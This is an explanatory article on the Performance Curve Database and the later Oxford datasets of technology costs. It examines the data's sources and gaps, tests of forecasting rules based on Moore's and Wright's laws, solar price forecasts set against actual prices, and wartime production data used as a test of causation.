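# The Performance Curve Database and the Oxford technology cost datasets

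## What the database contains, where it came from and what it leaves out

The Performance Curve Database is a public collection of yearly cost and production figures for several dozen technologies, from transistors and solar panels to polystyrene and beer. Béla Nagy and colleagues built it at the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre in New Mexico, to find out whether the costs of technologies fall regularly enough to forecast. Two much-cited studies took most of their data from it. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compared six proposed forecasting rules, and *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015; journal version 2016) estimated how far off such forecasts tend to be. J. Doyne Farmer, who co-wrote both, moved to Oxford between the two studies, and researchers there have since trimmed, corrected and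 added to the data.

### What one record holds

The transistor record has 38 yearly entries, each giving the price per transistor and the number made that year. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) calculated from these figures, in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, that the price fell by about 39 percent in an average year while production grew by about 80 percent. Over the whole series, transistors became roughly a hundred million times cheaper. Few other technologies in the database had prices that fell nearly as fast. The price of primary aluminum, which has a record of about the same length, fell by some 2 percent a year.

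A record of this kind, called a performance curve, shows how a technology's cost or performance changes with time or with the amount produced.

Unit cost, written $y_t$ for year $t$, is the inflation-adjusted cost of one unit of the technology, such as one transistor or one watt of solar capacity. In practice it is often a price. Nagy and colleagues admit that no single number measures how good a technology is, since a computer's speed, storage, size and looks matter as well as its cost. They chose unit cost because it is available for very different products.

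Cumulative production, $x_t$, is the total number of units made through year $t$, or $q_1 + q_2 + \dots + q_t$, where $q_t$ is the number made in year $t$. Economists also call it experience, on the theory that producers get better with practice. Few records go back to the first unit, so the early part of the sum is usually missing, and the Oxford researchers later estimated it.

Two hypotheses connect these quantities. Moore's law, in its original form, was Gordon Moore's prediction that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. The generalized version applies to any technology and holds that unit cost falls by a constant percentage each year:

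$$y_t = B e^{-mt}$$

Here $B$ sets the level of cost and $m$ sets how fast it declines, and each technology has its own values for both. Time is the only variable in the formula, so on this view progress does not depend on research budgets or sales.

Wright's law goes back to Theodore Wright's 1936 study of airplane manufacturing. It replaces the calendar with experience:

$$y_t = B x_t^{-w}$$

Under Wright's law, every doubling of cumulative production multiplies the cost by the same factor, $2^{-w}$, known as the progress ratio. Lafond and colleagues put $w$ at about 0.85 for transistors, so each doubling cut the price by about 44 percent, and the doublings came about every fourteen months. For photovoltaic modules, $w$ is 0.38 and the cut is about 23 percent. Which law holds matters to anyone who wants to speed up progress. If Wright's law holds, and if production really causes the savings,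 a government can make solar panels cheaper by buying more of them, whereas under Moore's law the cost falls with time no matter how many it buys.

The data favor neither law. McNerney, Farmer and Trancik (2010) emphasized this in *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* by using "experience curve" for any plot of cost against cumulative production, "whatever its shape". Many other researchers include Wright's formula in the term's definition.

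### From Santa Fe to Oxford

The database grew out of a dispute about energy. Farmer and Jessika Trancik, then colleagues at Santa Fe, reviewed the literature in *Dynamics of technological development in the energy sector* and found that the costs of wind and photovoltaics had followed much more regular trends than those of nuclear fission or natural gas. In *Patterns of technological evolution*, a lecture given in June 2008, Farmer listed the obstacles to forecasting from such trends: datasets that disagreed, prices used in place of costs, and a lack of tests on data that the curves had not been fitted to.

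This mattered because a disagreement between two datasets could change the estimated investment a technology needs several times over. In the lecture, Farmer showed two published curves for photovoltaics, one with a progress ratio of 0.74 and the other with 0.83. Another slide put the investment needed before a new energy technology could compete with coal at 30 billion dollars for a progress ratio of 0.75, 60 billion for 0.80 and 300 billion for 0.85.

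That August the Santa Fe Institute held a workshop, *Modeling Technological Innovation* (2008), for people who had been collecting and arguing over such curves. Its program lists the economist William Nordhaus, a critic of learning curves in climate models, and Christopher Magee of MIT, who studied rates of improvement across technologies. Gregory Nemet and Alan McDonald also spoke, and McDonald's talk was titled "Nuclear Power + Learning Curves = Frustration(squared)". The database includes data that Nemet and McDonald had published.

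By the following summer Nagy had joined the project. In a second lecture, *Patterns of technological evolution*, Farmer (2009) presented an early test of the forecasting rules on 17 series, including the transistor record. The group was working on theory alongside the data collection, which was the empirical half of the program. In *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009) modeled a technology as a set of interacting components to study how its cost would evolve.

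Nagy put the collection online on a site hosted by the Santa Fe Institute. In an undated abstract for a seminar in Oxford, he called it a "web enabled" database that might serve companies drawing up strategies, industries writing technology roadmaps, and governments setting policy on areas such as semiconductors, aviation and renewable energy. By July 2012, when Nagy and colleagues posted the preprint of their study, the collection had grown to 62 technologies, and they described it as the most expansive of its kind. The US National Science Foundation paid for the study under grant NSF-0738187, and the aircraft maker Boeing contributed part of the money. Nagy and colleagues stated that neither funder had a say in the design or the analysis.

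The 2013 study, published that February, still lists Farmer at the Santa Fe Institute. By August, when Farmer helped organize the Santa Fe Institute's *Getting Inside the Black Box* workshop, Farmer had moved to the Institute for New Economic Thinking at Oxford (INET Oxford). The US Department of Energy then funded an Oxford project on solar power, the Blavatnik School of Government's *Forecasting and influencing technological progress*, which aimed to improve cost forecasts and decide how to spread investment across competing energy technologies. Lafond's *Forecasting Technological Progress* later summarized a decade of INET's work on performance curves.

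The website remained in Santa Fe, and Lafond and colleagues still directed readers to it in September 2017. It is unclear whether the site works today or when it was last updated, but Our World in Data's *The cost of 66 different technologies over time* provides a copy of the series that Farmer and Lafond listed.

### Entry rules and sources

For the 2013 study, Nagy and colleagues included every series they could find that met a few conditions. Each series had to keep the same functional unit throughout, so that its first and last figures referred to the same kind of thing. It also had to include both production and either cost or price, and to cover at least ten years without a gap. The researchers kept the rules loose because they needed many series to get statistically significant results.

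The figures came from research articles, government reports and market research. Farmer and Lafond list ten publications, dated between 1984 and 2009, along with personal communications. The publications include Nemet's 2006 paper on photovoltaics and a 2001 survey of learning rates for energy technologies by McDonald and Leo Schrattenholzer. Farmer and Lafond added photovoltaic prices from the public releases of three market research firms, nuclear costs from two academic sources, and the cost of sequencing a human-size genome from a series by Kris Wetterstrand.

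The list of ten sources leaves out the one that did most to shape the collection, a book that the Boston Consulting Group, a management consultancy, published in 1972. Farmer and Lafond mention it to explain why the chemical lines all end together on their chart of all the series. The data for those lines came from the book, so they stop when it went to press.

### The 66 series

The best guide to the contents is a table by Farmer and Lafond, who removed technologies that were too similar to each other and sorted the remaining 66 series by industry. The percentages below are converted from their average yearly changes in the logarithm of cost.

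| Industry label | Number of series | Length in years | Average change per year, slowest to fastest decline | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 43 | 8 to 40 | 0% to −11% | ethylene, urea, aluminum |
| Energy | 10 | 10 to 34 | +14% to −10% | nuclear electricity, crude oil, photovoltaics |
| Hardware | 4 | 13 to 38 | −30% to −44% | transistors, DRAM, hard disks, laser diodes |
| Consumer goods | 4 | 21 to 22 | −1% to −8% | cars, black-and-white televisions, kitchen ranges |
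| Food | 4 | 18 to 79 | −1% to −3% | milk, beer, cane sugar, corn |
| Genomics | 1 | 13 | −57% | DNA sequencing |

About two thirds of the series are classed as chemical, a category that includes metals such as magnesium and titanium. Half of the series have 16 entries or fewer, and only eight have more than 30. American milk is by far the longest, at 79 years, and sorbitol, a sweetener, is the shortest, at eight. Five of the series would have failed the ten-year rule of 2013, and DNA sequencing would have failed because it lacks production data, so the 66 series are not simply the earlier 62 with four additions.

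The table has only four information technology series, all of them for hardware and all included in Farmer's early test of 2009. They include DRAM, the working memory of a computer, and laser diodes, the small lasers in disc players and fiber-optic links. No series covers software or artificial intelligence.

Geographic coverage is also uneven. The beer data come from Japan, the ethanol data from Brazil and the wind turbine data from Denmark, while the milk, corn and car data are American. Units differ between series. The data site Baselight lists urea in 1966 dollars per pound and Danish wind turbines in kroner per kilowatt. These differences don't matter as long as one compares rates of change rather than levels. Lafond and colleagues report that the car and milk series measure performance instead of cost, and that experience with cars is based on the distance people drove.

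Some near-duplicates got through the filter. Low-density polyethylene, the plastic used in carrier bags, appears twice under slightly different names, with costs falling by about 10 percent a year in one series and 8 percent in the other. Aluminum and magnesium also appear twice each. The cost of aluminum falls by about 2 percent a year in both series. Whether magnesium appears to be getting cheaper depends on the series. Its cost falls by about 4 percent a year in the 40-year series but has no detectable trend in the 19-year series, possibly because the two cover different periods or grades of metal.

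### What the collection leaves out

Farmer and Lafond call their dataset "motley" and say that availability was the main criterion for including a series. Lafond and colleagues add that the database draws on experience curves in the published literature and is not a representative sample of products, which limits how far their results apply elsewhere. Chemicals, for example, dominate because a consultancy published a book about them, not because they make up that much of technology as a whole. The consultancy was not neutral either, as it had been promoting industry-wide experience curves since the 1960s. Products whose costs followed no steady trend would have illustrated those curves poorly, and data on some of them probably went unpublished.

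A second weakness is that some series use prices instead of costs, and the two Oxford papers differ on how common this is. Farmer and Lafond write that prices appear "in a few cases", while Lafond and colleagues, using nearly the same data, write that cost figures are often unavailable. The photovoltaics series uses average selling prices of modules. Prices include a margin, so they can change even when costs don't. A manufacturer may sell below cost to win a market and recover the money later, in which case the price drops early and then falls more slowly than the cost.

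Quality is even harder to account for. A television set meets the rule about a constant functional unit, but a late model gives a far better picture than an early one, and the price per set misses that improvement. Statistical adjustments for quality need additional data, and Farmer and Lafond, who point to Robert Gordon's work on durable goods, judged the labor of making them prohibitive. The transistor has the same problem, since one transistor among millions on a chip is a different article from the separate component of the 1960s. Better quality can also raise costs, which looks like regress on a cost curve. McNerney, Farmer and Trancik mention that Ford went on to make better cars that cost more, and electricity from coal and nuclear plants became more expensive partly because the plants became cleaner and safer.

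Nagy and colleagues write that their data "almost certainly contain significant measurement and estimation errors" and that nobody can quantify these errors directly. The two magnesium series and the two photovoltaic curves in Farmer's lecture give some idea of how much sources can differ.

Farmer and Lafond reasonably argue that errors in the data should make forecasting look harder than it is, so they regard their results as a lower bound on how accurate forecasts can be. They also tried leaving out parts of the data and found that the basic results held. Nagy and colleagues argue that with many independent series, the biases should be random and largely cancel out.

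This works for random noise but less well for errors that make a series smoother than the truth, because a smoothed series is easier to forecast. Such errors arise, for example, when an analyst fills in a missing year by drawing a line between its neighbors. The assumption of independence is also doubtful, because 43 of the 66 series are chemical, many of those come from one book, and the products share raw materials, customers and a period of history. The series that end by 1972 don't cover the 1973 oil crisis, which sharply raised the price of the feedstock for plastics and other organic chemicals, so they can't show how wrong a 1972 forecast of the cost of ethylene would have been.

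The most serious gap is probably failed technologies. To qualify in 2013, a technology needed ten unbroken years of sales and published figures, so a product that its makers abandoned after four years could not be included. The hardware list has DRAM and hard disks but not bubble memory, a rival form of storage that manufacturers gave up on in the 1980s. Nagy and colleagues note that annual production rarely falls much in their database, which suggests that it contains few technologies in decline. The database does include some disappointments, such as nuclear power, whose costs rose by about 14 percent a year but which stayed on the market long enough to qualify.

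Noise makes forecasts look worse, but selecting technologies that lasted long enough to have a performance curve probably makes them look better. The surviving series cannot show how large this effect is. It matters most to someone judging a technology in its first few years, who cannot yet know whether it will last that long. Farmer ended his 2009 lecture on a similar point. He concluded that the improvement of existing technologies is predictable, then asked, "How to deal with new technologies?"

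## How the data were used to test forecasting rules in 2013 and 2016

Nagy and colleagues in 2013 and Farmer and Lafond in 2016 both tested forecasting rules by hindcasting, which means applying a rule to the data up to some past date and comparing the resulting forecasts with what followed. With the 38-year transistor record, for example, one can use the first ten years to forecast the price in each later year, then add the eleventh year and repeat. One long series yields hundreds of forecasts this way. Hindcasting is a harder test than measuring how closely a curve fits the whole record, because a rule with enough adjustable constants can fit the past well and still forecast badly.

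### Six rules and 62 technologies

Nagy and colleagues took six rules from the literature. Each predicts the logarithm of unit cost from the date $t$, the year's production $q_t$, cumulative production $x_t$, or a combination of these.

| Rule | Predicted $\log y_t$ | What drives the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Moore | $at + b$ | time |
| Wright | $a \log x_t + b$ | experience |
| Lagged Wright | $a \log (x_t - q_t) + b$ | experience up to the previous year |
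| Goddard | $a \log q_t + b$ | scale of current production |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | $a \log q_t + c \log (x_t - q_t) + b$ | scale and earlier experience |
| Nordhaus | $at + c \log x_t + b$ | time and experience |

The constants $a$, $b$ and $c$ differ between technologies. At each past date, the researchers estimated them by least squares from all the earlier data. They then scored every forecast by its logarithmic error, $\log y_t - \log \hat{y}_t$, where $y_t$ is the true cost and $\hat{y}_t$ is the forecast cost. A forecast of twice the true cost gives an error of the same size as a forecast of half of it.

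Combining the errors took more care. Forecasts ten years ahead miss by more than forecasts one year ahead, and forecasts made in neighboring years tend to miss in the same direction. Nagy and colleagues tried many ways of handling this and settled on a model in which the square root of the absolute error $|e|$ grows in a straight line with the forecast horizon $h$, the number of years ahead:

$$\sqrt{|e|} \approx \alpha + \beta h$$

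The researchers fitted a model to 37,745 errors, or 7,549 for each of five rules. The model assumed that technologies scatter around one common line for each rule, so it needed only 16 constants. Separate lines for every rule and technology would have needed 620.

Nordhaus's rule, which uses both time and cumulative production, fitted past data well but gave large and erratic forecast errors, so the researchers dropped it for overfitting. The two variables usually rise together, so a regression has little information to separate their effects.

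Wright's law forecast best, and Moore's law was almost as accurate. Goddard's rule had significantly larger errors than the others at short horizons, and the Sinclair rule did worse at long ones, probably because of its extra constant. Nagy and colleagues infer from Goddard's result that experience matters in addition to scale. They also infer that scale accounts for much of the predictability, since Goddard's rule was not much less accurate.

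The differences between rules were small. The starting error $\alpha$ ranged from 0.16 to 0.19 and the growth rate $\beta$ from 0.024 to 0.028. Differences between technologies, such as beer and transistors, were about ten times as large.

The growth rate of 2.5 percent a year in the study's summary applies to the square root of the forecast error, measured in base-10 logarithms, and is not a percentage error in the cost. In terms of cost, a typical ten-year forecast was off by a factor of about 1.5 and a typical twenty-year forecast by nearly 3.

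Wright's narrow lead also overstates the rule's usefulness for forecasting, because the hindcasts used actual production figures. The rule predicts cost from cumulative production, so a real forecaster would have to predict production first, as Nagy and colleagues acknowledge, and would make further errors in doing so. Moore's law avoids this problem because it predicts cost from the date alone.

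### Why the two laws nearly tie

D. Sahal had explained in 1979 why the two laws should be hard to tell apart. Suppose that cost falls exponentially, as Moore's law holds, and that cumulative production grows exponentially:

$$y_t = B e^{-mt}, \qquad x_t = A e^{gt}$$

The second equation gives $t = \frac{1}{g} \ln (x_t / A)$. Substituting this into the first gives

$$y_t = B \left( \frac{x_t}{A} \right)^{-m/g}$$

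This is Wright's law with exponent $w = m/g$, a result known as Sahal's identity. An industry with steady growth and steadily falling costs will therefore follow Wright's law even if experience does nothing to lower costs.

Lafond and colleagues estimated that the logarithm of photovoltaic cost changes by −0.121 a year and that of cumulative production by +0.318. The ratio of these rates, −0.38, matches the exponent they found for Wright's law. Nagy and colleagues made the same comparison for all 62 technologies and found that the fitted exponents clustered tightly around those predicted by the ratios.

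The two laws give different forecasts only when the growth rate of production changes, and Nagy and colleagues say their database has too few such cases to decide between them. The laws' nearly equal accuracy is therefore weak evidence about what causes costs to fall, but it means that a forecaster who expects production to keep growing at its old rate can use either one.

### From a trend line to a random walk

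Farmer and Lafond kept Moore's law but changed how it treats deviations from the trend. A fitted trend line treats each year's deviation as temporary. If solar panels are unusually expensive this year, it predicts that the price will return to the line next year. The 2013 study's solar forecast began with a sharp one-year drop because material costs had pushed prices up in the years before 2009, and the forecast started from the average trend line rather than the latest price. Industry experts did expect the price increase to be short-lived, but the trend line would have predicted a return regardless. Nagy and colleagues had considered starting from the latest price, but they kept the trend lines because earlier authors had used them and because the errors were more stable.

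Farmer and Lafond replaced the line with a random walk with drift:

$$\ln y_t = \ln y_{t-1} + \mu + n_t$$

The drift $\mu$ is the average yearly change in log cost, and $n_t$ is a random shock whose standard deviation $K$ is the volatility. Each shock permanently changes the price, and the next year's change starts from the new level. The forecast for $\tau$ years ahead is the latest log cost plus $\tau$ times the estimated drift. The estimated drift is the total change in log cost over the last $m$ years divided by $m$, so it depends only on the first and last prices in the window. Farmer and Lafond report that this rule forecasts better on average than a trend line, especially at short horizons.

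They wanted to study improving technologies, so they tested whether each of the 66 series had a downward drift that was unlikely to be due to chance. Thirteen series failed at the 10 percent level, which left 53. Only two of the thirteen, crude oil and nuclear electricity, had rising costs. The others were flat, or fell too slowly or erratically to pass. Brazilian ethanol failed even though its cost fell by about 5 percent a year.

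For the main test they set $m = 5$, so each forecast used six yearly prices. They chose this short window to get as many forecasts as possible, and they got 6,391 by forecasting up to 20 years ahead.

These forecasts are spread very unevenly across technologies. A series of length $T$ yields roughly $T^2/2$ forecasts before the limit applies, so the longest series, American milk, supplies 1,270 of the 6,391, and the shortest, sorbitol, supplies three. Milk, aluminum, magnesium, transistors, DRAM and photovoltaics together account for more than half. Farmer and Lafond checked that weighting every technology equally did not change the results qualitatively.

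Many of the forecasts overlap. A forecast made in 1990 for 2000 shares most of its years with one made in 1991 for 2001, so the 6,391 errors amount to far fewer than 6,391 independent tests. To allow for this, the researchers simulated thousands of artificial datasets with the same number of series and the same lengths, ran the same hindcasts on them, and compared the real errors with the simulated ones.

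### How the error grows

A random walk forecast goes wrong in two ways. New shocks arrive after the forecast date, and the forecaster has misjudged the drift. If shocks are independent, the expected squared error in log cost is

$$E[\mathcal{E}^2] = K^2 \left( \tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m} \right)$$

The $\tau$ term comes from the $\tau$ new shocks, each of which adds $K^2$ to the variance. The $\tau^2/m$ term comes from error in the estimated drift. An average of $m$ yearly changes has variance $K^2/m$, and the forecaster multiplies that average by $\tau$, which multiplies its variance by $\tau^2$. With a five-year window, the two terms are equal for a forecast five years ahead, and the drift term is four times as large as the shock term for a forecast twenty years ahead. A longer window reduces the drift term but not the shock term.

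The formula makes pooling possible because dividing each error by the technology's estimated volatility and by $\sqrt{\tau + \tau^2/m}$ puts the errors from a one-year forecast for milk and a fifteen-year forecast for DRAM on the same scale. If the model is right, all the rescaled errors should follow a single known distribution, Student's $t$. Its tails are fatter than a normal curve's because the forecaster also has to estimate the volatility. Estimating it from only five yearly changes doubles the expected squared rescaled error.

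Even so, the real squared errors were about twice as large as the formula predicted. Farmer and Lafond attributed the gap to autocorrelation, the tendency of a year of unusually fast progress to be followed by another. They changed the shock to $n_t = v_t + \theta v_{t-1}$, where $v_t$ is a fresh surprise and $\theta$ is the share of last year's surprise that carries over. The variance of the forecast error becomes

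$$K^2 \, \frac{\left[ (1+\theta)^2 - 2\theta/m \right] A - 2\theta}{1+\theta^2}$$

where $A = \tau + \tau^2/m$ is the factor from the simpler formula, which comes back when $\theta = 0$.

A value of $\theta = 0.63$ matched the observed errors well at horizons from 1 to 20 years. It implies a correlation of about 0.45 between one year's shock and the next.

It is less clear how much the value $\theta$ = 0.63 reflects technology itself. Farmer and Lafond chose it because it reproduced the forecast errors. When they averaged estimates from the individual series, they got 0.25, which makes the predicted errors too small. They think $\theta$ probably varies between technologies, but the series are too short to show how. The 0.63 may therefore also correct for other faults in the model. It is still impressive that one adjustable number fits twenty horizons.

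Longer windows improved the forecasts roughly as the formula predicts, up to 16 years, the longest window the researchers could test on a reasonable number of series. This suggests that drifts are fairly stable, which is a reason to use all the available history when making real forecasts.

### The solar forecasts and what happened

Farmer and Lafond did so for photovoltaic modules. The price in 2013 was \$0.82 a watt, the drift was −0.10, the volatility was 0.15, and there were 33 yearly changes to learn from. For 2024, eleven years ahead, the median forecast is

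$$0.82 \times e^{-0.10 \times 11} \approx 0.27$$

dollars a watt. The simple error formula gives a variance of $0.15^2 \times (11 + 121/33) = 0.33$. Including $\theta = 0.63$ raises it to 0.60, for a standard deviation of 0.77. The 95 percent range runs 1.96 standard deviations either way, which means dividing and multiplying the median by about 4.5. The result is \$0.06 to \$1.24, in 2013 dollars.

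Actual prices depend on the market. *Renewable power generation costs in 2025* (Dardour, Ayres and Zamora, 2026), a report for the International Renewable Energy Agency, gives prices for modules sold in Europe. The US National Laboratory of the Rockies (NLR) publishes cost benchmarks, and its *Residential PV* gives a global spot price and a US price. The last column adjusts for US inflation, which was a little over a third between 2013 and 2025.

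| Module price in 2024, per watt | As published | In 2013 dollars, approximately |
|---|---|---|
| Global spot price | \$0.10 | \$0.07 to \$0.08 |
| Europe, high-efficiency modules | \$0.20 | \$0.15 |
| Europe, bifacial modules | \$0.28 | \$0.20 |
| United States | \$0.39 | \$0.29 |
| Forecast median (95 percent range) | | \$0.27 (\$0.06 to \$1.24) |

All four prices lie within the range. The US price is close to the median, and module prices elsewhere fell faster than the old trend. But the range was so wide that prices were likely to fall within it. Its top is about twenty times its bottom, and even a 50 percent price increase would have been inside it.

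The prices are not strictly comparable either, since the \$0.82 came from market research firms' figures for average selling prices. Our World in Data's *Solar photovoltaic module price* joins the same history to European benchmark prices from 2010 onward, citing limited data. Some of the recent decline may also be temporary, since Dardour and colleagues report that overcapacity pushed Chinese manufacturers to sell close to or below cost.

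In the 2013 study, Nagy and colleagues forecast that electricity from household solar systems would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a range of 3 to 12 cents. The range reflects the size of a typical forecasting error and is much narrower than a 95 percent range would be.

In the United States the cost was well above 6 cents. The U.S. Department of Energy's *2020 Utility-Scale Solar Goal Achieved* (2017) put residential solar at 16 cents in 2017. The department's target for 2020 was 10 cents, according to Wagman's *SunShot Price Targets Are Hit Three Years Early* (2017). If the forecast is in dollars of about 2009, the last year of its data, the 16 cents is about 14 cents in those dollars.

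The cost of electricity in 2023 can be estimated from NLR's benchmarks of \$2.79 a watt for the system price, \$32 a year per kilowatt for running costs, and roughly 1,280 kilowatt-hours a year per kilowatt for average output. With the system price spread over 30 years at a real interest rate of 3 to 5 percent, the cost is 14 to 17 cents a kilowatt-hour, or about 10 to 12 cents in 2009 dollars. The cost in 2020 was therefore probably about twice the central forecast, near the top of the range or somewhat above it. The 2013 model projected errors of roughly that size as typical.

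Large solar plants did much better. Nagy and colleagues wrote that their electricity typically costs about two thirds as much as that from household systems, which lowers the forecast for 2020 to 4 cents. Dardour and colleagues give a global average of 6.1 cents in 2025 dollars for large plants completed that year, which is also about 4 cents in 2009 dollars.

Installation probably explains much of the difference. At NLR's 2024 prices, modules make up only about an eighth of the cost of an American household system. The rest includes inverters, wiring, labor and permits, and Farmer and Lafond had noted that non-module costs were falling more slowly. Nagy and colleagues' forecast for 2030, 2 cents with a range of 0.4 to 11, now looks optimistic for American homes. The U.S. Department of Energy's target for that year is 5 cents in 2019 dollars.

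### The thirteen technologies left out

One objection to the 2016 hindcasts is that they used knowledge no forecaster had at the time. Farmer and Lafond decided which technologies were improving by looking at each complete series, including the years they then treated as unknown. Someone forecasting the cost of nuclear power early in its history could not have known that the cost would keep rising, and so could not have excluded it for that reason.

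The objection is correct about the procedure. By the same counting rule as before, the thirteen series that the filter removed would have added about 1,650 hindcasts, a fifth of the possible total. A fair version would apply the test at each forecast date, using only the data available by then. With five yearly changes, a series passes at the 10 percent level only if its average decline is at least 0.69 times its volatility. For photovoltaics over the whole period the ratio is about 0.67, so a forecaster would have had to discard solar power in many five-year windows.

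It is harder to estimate how much the filter makes the forecasts look more accurate. It tends to remove technologies whose early progress stalled or reversed, for which a forecast of continued decline would have been too optimistic. However, the random walk can have a drift of zero or above, so it may also fit a series without a trend well. Nuclear power might have produced ordinary errors relative to its volatility of 0.22, because rising costs over a five-year window lead to a forecast of further increases. The 2013 study had no such filter and still found costs forecastable, though with different rules and a different measure of error.

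The forecasts may have been too optimistic even for the 53 technologies that remained, because costs tended to fall more slowly than forecast at horizons beyond 11 years. The data at those horizons are limited, but putting back technologies that stopped improving would be more likely to increase this bias than to remove it.

Farmer and Lafond checked whether their results depended on the choice of technologies. In 10,000 trials, they picked 26 of the 53 at random and recalculated the errors, which grew with the horizon in much the same way each time. This is good evidence that the result does not depend on a few of the retained series. It does not answer the objection, because every random half came from the 53 that had already passed the test, so none could include nuclear power. Running the same hindcasts on all 66 series would answer it.

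The problem is smaller for the solar forecast. By 2013 photovoltaics had 33 years of price changes and passed the test easily, so a forecaster could have applied the filter then without hindsight. But the value of 0.63, which sets the width of the solar range, comes from technologies chosen with hindsight and may be too small.

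## What Oxford researchers added after 2016

Farmer and Lafond's random walk predicts a technology's cost only from its past costs, so a government can't use it to predict whether buying more solar panels would make them cheaper. That requires data on both cost and production, which all three of the main datasets that the Oxford group added by 2022 include. One covers 51 technologies, mostly from the original database, another covers American weapons of the Second World War, and the third covers the energy technologies that might replace fossil fuels.

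### Production before the first record

Lafond and colleagues started with the 53 improving technologies from the 2016 study. They dropped DNA sequencing because it had no production figures, and electric ranges because output did not grow over the recorded period, which made it impossible to estimate how many had been made before then. They also extended the photovoltaic record from 34 years to 41.

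To estimate the production missing from before each record began, they assumed that output had always grown at the average rate of the recorded years. If output in the first recorded year is $Q$ and the growth rate is $g$, all earlier output adds up to

$$\frac{Q}{1+g} + \frac{Q}{(1+g)^2} + \dots = \frac{Q}{g}$$

A product with 10 percent growth therefore starts with ten years' worth of first-year output, and one with 1 percent growth starts with a hundred years' worth.

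This correction inflates the exponents of slow-growing products. American milk output grew by about 0.8 percent a year, so the correction adds about 125 years' worth of output before the data begin, and the 78 recorded years don't double that total. Over the same period the cost measure fell by almost 80 percent. A fall that large over less than one doubling gives an exponent $w$ of 2.59, which Lafond and colleagues write as −2.59. Without the correction, experience would have grown about a hundredfold, and comparing the first and last years would give an exponent of about 0.3.

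| Product | Output growth per year | Cost change per year | Years for experience to double | Exponent $w$ | Cost cut per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milk | 0.8% | −2% | over 90 | 2.59 | 83% |
| Neoprene rubber | 1.5% | −2% | 46 | 1.45 | 63% |
| Ethylene | 12% | −6% | 6 | 0.53 | 31% |
| Transistors | 80% | −39% | 1.2 | 0.85 | 44% |
| Photovoltaics | 37% | −11% | 2.2 | 0.38 | 23% |
| Wind turbines | 40% | −4% | 1.9 | 0.07 | 5% |

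The assumption of constant growth is hard to believe for neoprene, a synthetic rubber. It implies about 65 years' worth of output before the record begins, but DuPont started selling neoprene only in the early 1930s. The 13-year record probably starts around 1960, if it ends with the other chemical series from the Boston Consulting Group's book, which leaves about 30 years of earlier production. Output must have grown much faster at first, so the true exponent is probably lower. The correction hardly matters for photovoltaics, since it adds less than one megawatt.

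An inflated exponent does little harm to a forecast that assumes output will keep growing at its old rate. The yearly fall in log cost is $w$ times the yearly growth in log experience, and the correction raises $w$ while lowering that growth. The inflation matters much more when estimating how far extra production would reduce costs. The milk figures, for example, don't show that dairies could cut costs by 83 percent by doubling the milk ever produced. Lafond and colleagues acknowledge that their way of estimating early experience is largely untested.

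### Wright's law ahead by a little

With production histories in hand, Lafond and colleagues could test Wright's law in the same way that Farmer and Lafond had tested Moore's. They fitted yearly changes instead of levels:

$$\ln y_t - \ln y_{t-1} = -w \left( \ln x_t - \ln x_{t-1} \right) + \eta_t$$

Here $\eta_t$ is a random shock. The researchers kept the six-year windows and 20-year limit of the earlier hindcasts, and used actual production for the later years.

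Even with this advantage, Wright's law beat Moore's law only slightly. Its lead was clearest at the longest horizons, where there were few forecasts to compare. Their errors were usually in the same direction and of similar size.

The rules are hard to separate because cumulative production is a sum, and a sum smooths out good and bad years. Lafond and colleagues showed that if log output grows by $g$ a year on average, with variance $\sigma_q^2$ around that average, the yearly growth of log experience has a variance of only about

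$$\sigma_q^2 \tanh(g/2)$$

When a product's output grows by 10 percent a year, the growth rate of experience fluctuates less than a quarter as much as the growth rate of output. Experience therefore grows at a nearly constant rate, and by Sahal's identity, Wright's law and Moore's law become nearly equivalent.

Smooth growth also makes the exponent harder to estimate. Lafond and colleagues derived the expected squared error of a Wright's law forecast $\tau$ years ahead, based on $m$ yearly changes:

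$$\sigma_\eta^2 \left( \tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m} \cdot \frac{r_f^2}{s^2 + r_p^2} \right)$$

In this formula $\sigma_\eta$ is the standard deviation of the shocks, $r_p$ and $r_f$ are the average growth rates of log experience before and after the forecast date, and $s^2$ is the variance of the past growth rates. If experience always grows at the same rate, the last fraction equals 1 and the formula becomes the one for Moore's law. Uneven growth lowers the fraction, because the forecaster has seen how costs respond to both fast and slow growth. With the full-record figures and unchanged average growth, the fraction is about 0.85 for photovoltaics and above 0.99 for ethylene, so knowing ethylene's production history adds almost nothing to the forecast.

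The choice of technologies made a clear result less likely. The two laws' forecasts diverge when output is flat, but the researchers had to leave out electric ranges, whose output was flat, because of the correction for early production.

Lafond and colleagues list the fitted values for all 51 technologies. Readers can get the yearly costs from Our World in Data's copy instead of the Santa Fe website, but testing Wright's law also requires the production figures.

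### Military orders as a test of cause and effect

Even complete production records would not show whether production lowers costs, because low prices also raise demand. If solar panels become cheaper because of a discovery in another industry, people buy more of them, so cumulative production rises as cost falls even if production did nothing to lower the cost. Economists call this problem reverse causality.

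Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, explain it with a model by Nordhaus. Cost falls with experience at a true exponent $b$, and also falls by $a$ a year for unrelated reasons. Demand grows by $d$ a year regardless of price, and rises by $\epsilon$ percent for each 1 percent cut in price. If everything grows steadily, someone who fits Wright's law to the results will find an exponent of

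$$\frac{a + bd}{d + \epsilon a}$$

Suppose that experience has no effect, so $b = 0$, while $a$ and $d$ are both 5 percent and $\epsilon$ is 1. The fitted exponent is then 0.5, so each doubling of production wrongly appears to cut the cost by 29 percent.

Wartime orders help because armies buy what they need to fight, largely regardless of price, which brings $\epsilon$ close to zero. American defense spending rose almost thirtyfold between 1940 and 1942. In 1940 the government's criteria for placing contracts included price, but by March 1942 the War Production Board's only criteria were fast delivery, keeping the best factories free for the most difficult products, and a preference for firms that needed little new machinery.

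Even when demand is fixed ($\epsilon = 0$), the fitted exponent is $b + a/d$, which still mixes the effect of experience with that of time. To separate the two, researchers need production that grows unevenly, as it did during the war. Ford's output of the M-20 armored car peaked at 400 a month in September 1943 and fell sharply by the following spring, while the labor needed per car continued to fall. This suggests that current scale was not the main cause of the decline in labor. Either experience or time could have been responsible, so Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer compared many products with different production histories.

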